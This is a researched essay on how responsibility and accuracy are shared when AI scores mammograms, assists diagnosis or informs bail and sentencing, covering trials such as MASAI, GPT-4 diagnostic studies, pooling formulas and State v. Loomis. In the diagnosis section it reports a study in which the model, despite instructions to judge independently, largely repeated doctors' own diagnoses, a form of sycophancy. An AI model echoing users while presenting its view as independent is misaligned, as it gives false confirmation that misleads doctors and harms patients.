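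Setting the cut-off between one reader and two involves a similar choice. In the first report, covering about 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found 4.7 cancers per 1,000 women among those with scores of 8 or 9, compared with 5.1 per 1,000 in the control group. Women with these scores therefore had roughly an average risk of cancer, but they got one reader while women in the control group got two. Their reader also had the program's marks, which may have more than made up for the lack of a second reader. It is unclear from the trial whether they did, because the researchers didn't run the program on the control group's mammograms and so cannot compare women with the same score across the two groups. They plan to store the images for later analysis.

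The vendor influences the cut-off too, because its software determines which mammograms score 10. The scale is supposed to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but in MASAI only 7.2 percent got a 10. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. Installing an update can therefore change which women get two readers, even if the hospital's cut-off stays the same.

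### A cancer with a score of 4

Suppose a woman's mammogram scores 4. One radiologist reads it and sees nothing wrong, and 14 months later the woman finds a lump. It is cancer, and doctors who look back at the old image can see a faint trace of it.

The radiologist had the final say and could have recalled her. In the first report, radiologists recalled 35 of the 3,697 women who scored 4, and one of them had cancer. But such cancers were extremely rare. Radiologists had to read about 5,000 mammograms from women who scored 1 to 7 to find one cancer, which takes around 100 hours. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, noted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer.

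The trial's designers, Lång and colleagues, also intended the score to influence the radiologist, and wrote that they wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them less likely to overlook a cancer. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it makes a radiologist harder to blame for not being suspicious enough of a score of 4. She is still at fault if the tumour was conspicuous, but often it will not have been. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

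The programme's managers chose to have only one radiologist read a mammogram that the AI scored 4. They could have set a lower cut-off for double reading, hidden low scores from the radiologist, or sent a random sample of low-scoring mammograms to a second reader. It is doubtful that a second reader would have helped this woman. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, and the gain must be much smaller among women with low scores, who so rarely have cancer. The managers also have a good defence of the policy, which is that it found more cancers overall. But it may have left this woman worse off, and they still owe her an explanation of why only one person read her mammogram.

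ScreenPoint, the vendor, controlled the score. It chose the training images and set the program to show no marks on mammograms that score below 8, so the radiologist got no hint of where to look. Any program of this kind will score some cancers low, so a low score for a cancer doesn't prove that the software was defective. ScreenPoint would be more clearly at fault if it had misrepresented how often this happens, or had failed to warn customers that an update it released made it more common.

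The radiologist is the most exposed to blame of the three. Lång and colleagues say that leaving her the final decision is a practical way to meet "established medicolegal requirements", given the legal uncertainty about AI that reads alone. Her role therefore keeps the arrangement legally familiar, partly because a patient can still hold a person responsible. She could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a cut-off she didn't choose, though she has more control than that term usually implies.

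### What happens when the program is wrong

A radiologist can correct the program only if she notices its mistakes. In 2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reported an experiment on this with 27 radiologists. They read mammograms shown with ratings supposedly suggested by an AI, using BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

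This experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it couldn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. In a later British study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, ten readers from the National Health Service's screening programme read the same cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results, which appeared in July 2026. For the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

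When the program wrongly flagged healthy women, readers were right more often with it than without it. Experienced radiologists seem to be better at dismissing a false mark than at finding an unmarked cancer. Taib and colleagues therefore advise vendors to set thresholds that minimise missed cancers without adding so many marks that readers slow down.

The size of the drop would probably be different in a clinic. Forty of the 60 test cases had cancer, compared with about one in 200 at a real screening, and the test included an unusually large share of program errors so that the researchers could study them. More importantly, the drop applies only to cases the program gets wrong. In a different eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists found cancer more accurately with AI support and spent less time looking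 at the parts of the breast that weren't suspicious. A program can help radiologists find more cancers in total and also lead them to miss some they would have found alone.

MASAI measured the overall result, which was favourable. Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores had not introduced a harmful automation bias, because false alarms had not increased. But that evidence only rules out a bias in which radiologists recall too many women because the program gave them high scores. A radiologist who reads less carefully after seeing a low score, such as 4, would miss cancers. The later count of interval cancers suggests that such lapses did little harm overall, but it doesn't show how often they happened among women with low scores.

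### How mock jurors judge the radiologist

If a patient sues, jurors will know the program's result when they judge the radiologist's reading. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI.

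| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56 percent |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50 percent |
| The AI also missed it, and how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33 percent |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75 percent |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. There is some reason to treat the AI's finding as relevant, because if a program could detect the bleed, a careful doctor perhaps should have seen it too. But the strength of that inference depends on the program's record. If it flags many healthy patients, radiologists have to overrule it constantly, and one disastrous overruling looks much worse in court than it did at the time. The lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, suspects that people think of AI as "magic". Telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more lenient toward the radiologist.

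Jurors who punish disagreement with AI could lead radiologists to recall more women. In MASAI's first report, the program put 490 women in its top 1 percent. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 had cancer. If the radiologists had recalled all 490 to protect themselves, they would have recalled 301 more women, raising total recalls by about a third. A few of those women may have had cancers that turned up later, but most would have received a frightening letter and gone through unnecessary tests.

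The number of times a radiologist reads a scan may also affect whether people blame her for an error. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment by Bernstein's team, with 282 participants. Nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan once, but only 53 percent did when she had read it twice, although she reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases. A hospital could reduce its legal risk by requiring two readings of every scan, but it would lose some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

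The participants were lay people judging short written cases about brain and chest scans, not jurors who had heard expert witnesses discuss a mammogram. Still, the results suggest that the radiologist who missed the cancer with a score of 4 would fare better in court than one who dismissed a score of 10, especially if her lawyer explained how often the program gives cancers a low score.

### Leaving low scores to AI alone

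Since radiologists find so few cancers in mammograms with low AI scores, a programme could stop having them read those mammograms. The table gives a rough idea of how many cancers would then be missed, using the first MASAI report's count of what radiologists found at each score.

| Scores left to AI alone | Mammograms no radiologist would read | Cancers found by radiologists that the AI would have cleared | False alarms avoided |
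|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 20,693 | 4 | 126 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 253 |
| 1–9 | 36,815 | 36 | 404 |

Extending the AI's authority from scores of 1–4 to 1–7 would miss two more cancers and save 9,771 readings, or about 98 hours of work per missed cancer. Extending it to 9 would miss another 30 cancers and save another 6,351 readings, or about four hours per missed cancer. Many people who would accept the first trade-off would reject the second. However, the counts at low scores are very small, and some of the recalls were for lumps or other symptoms that women had reported themselves. Any decent programme would still investigate those symptoms.

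The Spanish trial AITIC tested this approach on 31,301 women in Córdoba, using the same version of Transpara. In the AI strategy, the program cleared low-risk mammograms by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto reports the results, published in March 2026, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent, and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The recall rate also rose, from 4.8 to 5.5 percent. For every 1,000 women, that is seven more recalls and one more cancer found, or about six additional false alarms per additional cancer. MASAI had seven additional false alarms for 76 additional cancers.

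The Córdoba researchers applied both strategies to every woman, so two radiologists also read the mammograms that the AI had cleared. This made the trial safer than the policy it tested. A screening programme that adopted the policy would drop those readings, and a woman with a score of 4 would then have an entirely AI-led decision, like the hospital patient in the opening example whose scan no doctor saw. The researchers say the legal and safety questions this raises still need study.

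## Diagnosis with a language model that speaks first, speaks second or is pooled with doctors

A screening program like the one in MASAI scores a scan for a single disease. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn a written account of a patient into a list of possible diagnoses with reasons for each. A hospital could show a doctor that list before she forms a view, show it afterwards, or use a formula to combine her list with the model's. The first two arrangements are human-led, because the doctor submits the final answer, and the third is fused. Researchers have tried all three on much the same task, diagnosing patients from written cases.

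### A chatbot that outscored the doctors using it

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a late-2023 study in which 50 doctors worked on written cases. According to eWeek, 24 of them were still in training. Half could use ChatGPT and half had only conventional resources. Access to ChatGPT did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, but ChatGPT alone outscored both groups, with a median score of 92 percent, against 74 percent for the doctors without it.

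The researchers suggested that the doctors lacked skill and experience in prompting the chatbot. Nearly a third of the doctors had never used generative AI. To get the right answer from ChatGPT, a doctor in that group would have needed to prompt it well and then recognise the answer as correct, though a lawyer might say the answer was readily available to her.

### The same cases with the AI first or second

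Several of the same researchers then built a system that didn't depend on the doctor's prompting. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions, without retraining it. They told it to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's, comment on every diagnosis and invite discussion.

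Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six cases in an hour. The cases described real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from.

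In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the system and could use its analysis from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered with conventional resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and finally kept or revised their answers. The average score was 85 percent with the AI first, 82 percent with the AI second and 75 percent without AI.

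The 75 percent is the average of the answers that the AI-second doctors gave before they turned to the AI, not the result of a separate control group. Their improvement of about seven points therefore includes anything they would have gained from looking at the case again. The AI probably accounts for most of the improvement, but a group that took a second look without AI would have shown whether it does.

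The three-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance, since Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gap of ten points. The AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher on what the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. These decisions matter most to a patient, but the result is less solid than it looks because the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 points and this was one of several secondary comparisons. The researchers also used a test that treats each case as separate evidence, although each doctor contributed about four cases and a doctor who does well on one will tend to do well on the others.

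AI advice also made some answers worse. In the AI-second group, the score for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8 percent of all cases). Eleven of those 12 scores fell by one point out of four. The trial cannot show whether any of the mistakes would have hurt a patient.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found the same mixture with a different system. With AI help, physicians corrected between 35 and 47 percent of the diagnoses they had first got wrong, but they sometimes gave up correct diagnoses for the AI's wrong ones. The paper measures each physician's net benefit by subtracting the second rate from the first. That can mislead, because a good doctor has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. If she is right in a share $p$ of cases, corrects a share $c$ of her mistakes and abandons a share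 $m$ of her correct answers, her accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,c - p\,m.$$

A doctor who is right in 750 of 1,000 cases and corrects 40 percent of her mistakes gains 100 correct diagnoses. She loses that gain if she also abandons about 13 percent of her initially correct diagnoses.

### Three figures for the AI alone

Everett and colleagues report the score of the AI working alone as 87 percent in their results, 89.5 percent in their discussion and 90 percent in their abstract. The 87 percent is an average, and the 89.5 percent is a median, which is higher because a few poor answers pull the average down. The abstract's figure is probably the median, rounded. If so, the abstract compares the AI's median with the doctors' averages, which makes the AI look about three points better than comparing averages would. The 87 percent is the fairer figure to compare with the doctors' averages of 85,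 82 and 75 percent.

Even that figure is uncertain, because it rests on 30 of the model's answers, five for each case, drawn from the AI-first group before the doctors had contributed. The model also listed seven next steps when the exercise allowed three, and it had not been told to rank them, so the researchers counted the first three. They found no significant difference between the AI alone and the doctors who used it. But with so few answers, the trial could have missed a real difference of several points, so it doesn't show that adding a doctor is harmless or helpful.

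GPT-4 is also an old model. The doctors took part between December 2024 and January 2025, and by October 2026 researchers were using GPT-6 models for routine work such as extracting data from papers. A current model would probably score higher on its own, but it is harder to say whether doctors would use its advice any better.

### Anchoring in both directions

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer seen, despite later evidence. Everett and colleagues expected it in the AI-first doctors, who might settle on the model's diagnosis before thinking of their own. They also noticed something similar in the model's output when the AI came second.

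To check, they took 29 cases from each group and counted how often the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. This happened in 48 percent of AI-second cases. For comparison, they matched AI-second doctors' diagnoses with the lists that the model had produced for the same patients in the AI-first group, where it saw only the case. All three diagnoses appeared in only 3 percent of these matches. The gap was smaller for next steps, which overlapped completely in 52 percent of AI-second cases and 24 percent of the comparison matches.

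The model had explicit instructions to analyse the patient before considering the doctor's answers. However, the doctors pasted in the case and their answers together, and a language model generates its reply from all the text it receives, so an instruction to ignore part of that text is a weak safeguard. Everett and colleagues link the result to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may come from training that rewards replies people like. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers looked for the overlap only after seeing the transcripts and their sample covered only two of the six cases, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

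This complicates the comparison between AI first and AI second, because the two groups differed both in when the doctors saw the advice and in what it contained. The AI-first doctors may have done better on final diagnoses because early advice is more persuasive, or because the advice included ideas they had not thought of.

An older experiment avoided the problem by using an image-reading program, whose output could not depend on what the doctor thought. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the program's results together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before seeing them and could then revise it.

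The radiologists who immediately saw the program's results agreed with 71 percent of its positive flags, compared with 65 percent for the other group. On findings where experts rarely disagree, they were slightly more accurate when the program was right (96 percent compared with 94) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (62 percent compared with 66). The extra agreement came almost entirely from non-urgent findings. For findings that needed immediate care, the two groups confirmed nearly the same share of flags, perhaps because radiologists look more carefully when an animal's life is at stake.

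Doctors who gave a provisional answer first rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5 percent of those on which they and the program disagreed. Since the program was more accurate overall than either group, they often kept mistakes. Giving a provisional answer protects doctors from bad advice partly by making them less open to any advice. The AI-second doctors in the later trial were far more willing to revise. Even the 14 who entered only the required text and never discussed the case further with the model all changed something. A written critique may be more persuasive than a red triangle beside the name of a finding, but the tasks differed in too many ways to be sure.

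The triangle, which appeared when the program's confidence reached 60 percent, had a strong effect of its own. Among radiologists who saw the results immediately, 20 percent reported a finding when confidence was just below that threshold and 48 percent did when it was just above. The people who chose the threshold therefore influenced what the radiologists saw in the image, although the radiologists made every decision themselves.

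### What a copied second opinion is worth

A patient who asks for a second opinion wants to know whether another doctor would independently reach the same conclusion. If the second doctor has copied the first one's notes, their agreement provides no evidence about the patient's condition.

A simplified example gives an idea of the loss. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a doctor is right 75 percent of the time and a model is right 87 percent of the time. These numbers come from the trial's scores, which are marks for whole answers and not rates of correct diagnosis, so they are only illustrative. If the two make their errors independently and agree, the chance that they are right is

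$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.87}{0.75 \times 0.87 + 0.25 \times 0.13} \approx 95\%.$$

If the model always copies the doctor, its agreement leaves the chance that she is right at 75 percent. If it copies her in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest, agreement raises the chance to about 83 percent. A doctor who doesn't know about the copying will believe the chance is 95 percent.

The doctors in the trial had no obvious way to notice this. Nearly all of them said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses (97 percent in the AI-second group and 96 percent in the AI-first group). The advice was still useful, since the model listed five diagnoses to the doctor's three and commented on the doctor's list, and scores went up. But it was much more valuable as a source of further ideas than as confirmation.

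Suppose a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung when the patient has pneumonia. The model repeats her suspicion, she orders no further tests and the patient deteriorates. She can truthfully say that she sought a second opinion and that it supported her. If she thought that opinion was independent, she was mistaken about something important, and the people who built and bought the system were the ones who could have told her. They could also have prevented the problem easily, because the software can send the model the case without the doctor's answer, store the reply and show it once she has committed to a diagnosis. A few doctors in the trial pasted in only the case, against instructions, and so may have got a more independent opinion than their colleagues.

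The order also affects what anyone can find out afterwards. In the reverse mistake, the patient has a clot and the doctor treats him for pneumonia because the model ranked pneumonia first. If the AI came second, the file shows that she wrote "clot" and then replaced it, which looks bad for her but lets the hospital see how the advice led to the error. If the AI came first, nobody can tell whether she would have thought of a clot without it, and she may not know herself. Everett and colleagues could count 12 worsened cases in the AI-second group because those doctors had answered beforehand. The AI-first group may have had as many or more, but it had no earlier answers to compare.

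Asking for the doctor's view first adds little time. The AI-second doctors took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half longer if the six doctors who did not follow the procedure are excluded. The veterinary study found no difference in time.

### Weighing votes by formula

A hospital could fix in advance how much weight to give the doctor's judgment and the model's, instead of letting the doctor decide how much to trust the model. There is a best way to set these weights if the question has two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand, such as disease or no disease, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The judges, here the doctor and the model, must also make their errors independently, and each judge $i$ must be right with probability $p_i$ whichever answer is true.

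A "yes" from judge $i$ multiplies the odds of disease by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a "no" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. Let $x_i$ be $+1$ for a yes and $-1$ for a no. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{disease} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{no disease} \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Disease is more likely than not when the sum is positive, so no other way of counting the votes will be right more often. A judge who is right half the time does no better than a coin flip and has a weight of zero.

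With the illustrative figures, a doctor at 0.75 has a weight of $\ln 3 = 1.10$ and a model at 0.87 has a weight of 1.90. The table shows the results when the model's vote is no.

| Doctors' votes | Sum of weights | Probability of disease | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes | −0.80 | 31% | No disease |
| Two yes | +0.30 | 57% | Disease |
| Two yes, one no | −0.80 | 31% | No disease |
| Three yes | +1.39 | 80% | Disease |

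One doctor's vote can never change the model's answer, so pooling it with the model's is exactly as accurate as using the model alone, at 87 percent. Two doctors who agree with each other outvote the model, but adding a second doctor raises accuracy only to about 89 percent. If a third doctor sides with the model against those two, the model's answer stands.

A single doctor could still contribute by reporting how sure she is in each case. If her confidence is honest and well calibrated, it can replace her average accuracy in the formula, and she overrides the model whenever she is more than 87 percent sure. A vote alone would leave out her knowledge of which cases she understands best.

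The result also depends on a value choice about how much worse it is to miss the disease than to raise a false alarm. By the rule for cut-offs given earlier, if a miss is five times as bad, the hospital should order more tests whenever the probability of disease exceeds one in six. A yes from the doctor alone, which leaves the probability at 31 percent, is then enough, though her no still cannot cancel the model's yes. With these accuracies, her yes becomes enough when a miss is a little more than twice as bad as a false alarm, so whoever sets that ratio decides whether her vote can affect the decision.

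### The doctor whose vote cannot count

If all errors are weighted equally, the doctor and the model would disagree in about 315 of 1,000 cases. The model would be right in about 217 of those and the doctor in about 98, so following the model would give those 98 patients a wrong result even though their own doctor had the right one.

Suppose one of them is the patient with the clot. The doctor votes for a clot, the model votes against it, and the hospital sends him home. The doctor doesn't meet the control condition for moral responsibility, because she couldn't have changed the result by voting differently. If the hospital's form still has a space for her signature, and his family's lawyer finds it, she becomes an almost pure case of a moral crumple zone. The people who adopted the formula could have changed the outcome. They have a respectable defence, since the same rule protected more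 than twice as many patients from their doctors' mistakes, but they are the ones who must make that defence to the patient.

The doctor may keep some responsibility outside the formula. If she knows something the accuracy figures do not reflect, such as a detail the patient mentioned only to her, she should be able to take the case out of the pool. If the hospital gives her that right, she regains some control and can deserve blame for not using it. But if she uses it whenever she disagrees, the arrangement becomes human-led again and the weights no longer affect the decision.

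If two doctors outvote the model and are wrong, each could have prevented the error by voting the other way, so each had control. Neither can use the other's vote as an excuse, because the result required both votes.

The doctors' power to override the model depends on the weights. If the hospital installs a better model, right 95 percent of the time, its weight rises to 2.94. Two agreeing doctors, with a combined weight of 2.20, can no longer override it, and three would have to agree. The update would improve accuracy but remove the doctors' joint control without anyone having debated the change. Staff should at least know when this happens, because a doctor who thinks her vote still counts may press her view less forcefully in other ways.

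All these calculations assume independent errors, which is seldom true of people with similar training. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, tested medical novices who were learning to diagnose lung cancer from scans. They simulated committees in which a third novice broke ties between two others. The committees were more accurate than the average individual, but in every condition they were less accurate than they would have been with independent errors. On the researchers' measure, the shortfall was 0.06 among novices without AI, 0.07 among those who had used AI only in training, and 0.02 among those who had it while diagnosing. So an AI tool does not necessarily make people err alike, and how a hospital introduces it seems to matter. The formula would be least reliable in an arrangement like Everett and colleagues'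 AI-second group. If the model's vote partly repeats the doctor's, the formula counts her opinion twice and overstates the certainty of the result.

### Pooling when there are thousands of possible diagnoses

Real diagnosis usually calls for an open-ended answer rather than a yes or no. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) pooled such answers for 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals. Physicians had already submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most probable diagnoses in each case.

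People and models often use different words for the same illness, so software first matched every answer to a standard medical vocabulary. A diagnosis then earned points from each list it appeared on. If judge $j$ has weight $w_j$ and puts diagnosis $d$ in position $r_j(d)$, its total is

$$S(d) = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{r_j(d)}.$$

Judges who leave out the diagnosis add nothing. The researchers learned the weights from some of the cases and tested them on the rest.

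One doctor can change the result even when the model has more weight. Suppose the model has a weight of 1.5 and the doctor has a weight of 1. The model ranks pneumonia first and a clot second, and the doctor ranks a clot first. Pneumonia gets 1.5 points. The clot gets 0.75 from the model for second place and 1 from the doctor, so it moves to the top with 1.75. Neither the model nor the doctor decided this alone, because if the model had not listed a clot, pneumonia would have stayed first and the clot would have come second.

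Zöller and colleagues found that combining one physician with one model gave better results than either alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. The combination helped because physicians and models made different errors. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34 to 54 percent of cases, and in about a third of those an individual physician had included it, usually in first place. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong answer, because there are so many possible diagnoses. Pooling their answers therefore tends to favor the correct diagnosis.

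The researchers simulated these collectives, so no physician worked with a model or saw the combined list. They regard the improvement as an upper bound on what clinics could expect, partly because the platform's editors select cases for their teaching value. The models are also now old. Adding a physician helped the best model least, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

Two features of the method matter for responsibility. Many physicians had diagnosed only a few of the cases, so the researchers gave every physician the same weight. An outstanding specialist therefore counted as much as a weak colleague and could reasonably object if the pool overruled her. The ranking reflects only how likely each diagnosis is. The researchers did not consider the treatments that would follow, so a deadly but unlikely illness ranks no higher for being deadly, and somebody still has to decide whether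 to test for it. Zöller and colleagues suggest showing the combined list to the physician responsible for the final diagnosis. Pooling would then be one step in a human-led decision, and that physician would make the ethical judgement about testing.

### When a combination beats its better half

If people and AI together were reliably better than either alone, a hospital could keep a doctor in charge without losing accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested whether they are by combining the results of 106 experiments from many fields. They used Hedges' $g$, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores.

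People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better alone. The combination beat both when people were better ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$).

In one of the experiments, for example, the AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, and people with the AI 69 percent. On the birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it often reject the AI's correct answers. If that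 is right, doctors supervise AI best on the tasks they already do well, where they need its help least.

Most of these experiments predate chatbots, and people might have learned to work with AI since then. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI by itself. AI agents also did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, a large error is less likely because the results agree with those of the earlier, conventional analysis.

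In over 95 percent of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. The losses therefore mainly show what happens when an AI advises a person. They don't contradict the gains from pooling, where nobody can discard a correct answer on a hunch. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such comparisons do not establish causes. In a hospital, the model might list possible diagnoses while the doctor examines the patient and finds out which risks the patient is willing to take.

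Everett and colleagues' trial fits the general pattern, with assisted doctors at 82 and 85 percent and the AI alone at 87, but the differences are too small to prove anything. If better models widen the gap, a hospital that gives doctors the final word will accept some wrong diagnoses that the model alone would have avoided. It may have good reasons, since a written case contains little of what a patient cares about and patients may want a person who can explain the decision, but the choice would be the hospital's. A doctor who carefully overrules the model and is wrong has done what the hospital asked of her, and the hospital should have expected some of those errors when it gave doctors the final word.

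## Risk scores in bail and sentencing decisions

Many American courts give judges a risk score, a number based on how often people with records similar to the defendant's missed court or were arrested again. Judges see these scores at bail hearings, where they decide what happens to a defendant before trial, and sometimes at sentencing. At a bail hearing, the score helps the judge guess whether the defendant would come to court if released, which the judge never learns if he is kept in jail until trial. Unlike AI that drafts a ruling, a score leaves the judge to decide and to give the reasons, so the arrangement is human-led.

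### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a score for bail hearings. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record to predict whether, before trial, they will miss a hearing, be arrested again or be arrested again for violence. A clerk could calculate it by hand, so it is hardly AI in the modern sense. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*.

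A hypothetical 21-year-old is arrested for a non-violent offence while another charge is pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction and one felony conviction, has served a jail sentence and has never missed a hearing. The table applies the points listed in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which promotes the tool.

| Fact | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
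|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| Prior conviction of any kind | 1 | – |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 9 |
| Score on the scale of 1 to 6 | 3 | 6 |

The predicted events are defined broadly. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* defines failure to appear as missing a hearing when the court responds by issuing a warrant or taking similar action, so a defendant who mixes up the date can count as well as one who flees the state. A new arrest includes a citation or summons and does not require a conviction, so the score partly predicts what the police will do.

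Each court system then needs a table that turns scores into recommendations. In a sample table from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and the Calaveras County Probation Department in California, people with this man's first score are 81 percent likely to appear, and people with his second are 47 percent likely to stay free of arrest. The table recommends releasing him with reminders, phone check-ins and a monthly office visit. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the same two scores at the highest of its five risk levels, for which it recommends a detention hearing, where a judge considers whether to keep him in jail.

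The percentages may also be wrong for a particular county. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research warns in its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* that a county will not know its own rates until it has used the tool and analysed the results. Policy Research Associates (2025) did that analysis for Pennington County and found that the failure-to-appear score predicted poorly and showed racial and gender bias. They recommended that the county not use the score to set release conditions.

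### From a 20 percent chance to a jail cell

Suppose the score is accurate and 100 defendants each have a 20 percent chance of missing court. If the judge releases them all, about 20 will miss a hearing. If the judge jails them all, none will, but about 80 people will be jailed who would have come to court. By the same rule as for the cancer cut-off, jailing them is right only if preventing one missed hearing matters at least as much as sparing four people needless detention, and the score does not measure how much either matters.

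The trade-off also depends on the alternatives to jail. If text-message reminders prevented a third of the missed hearings, about 13 of the 100 defendants would still miss one. Jailing all 100 would then prevent 13 missed hearings and hold 87 people needlessly, or nearly seven for each missed hearing prevented. A judge might accept that in a murder case whose witnesses are old and ill, but reject it for shoplifters. The PSA takes little account of such differences. As Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research points out, someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low.

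Local officials make part of this judgement in advance. Under the guide, each county should assemble a team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, jail staff and others to choose the level of supervision for every box in the table. The guide leaves detention out of the table because the law determines who is eligible for detention and the table is meant to apply only after a judge has decided on release. New Orleans went further by attaching a detention hearing to certain scores. The people who drew up its table therefore decided which defendants would face a hearing, though a judge still makes the decision there.

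### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on risk scores concerns sentencing. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe. Loomis was rated high-risk on all three of the program's scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison.

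The judge still cited the scores when he ruled out probation. His reasons were "the seriousness of the crime" and the extremely high risk of reoffending that Loomis's history and the risk assessment suggested. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS scores in his sentencing violated his right to due process. He said he could not check that his sentence was based on accurate information, because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. He also argued that his sentence was not individualized, because the scores describe groups, and he objected that COMPAS takes gender into account.

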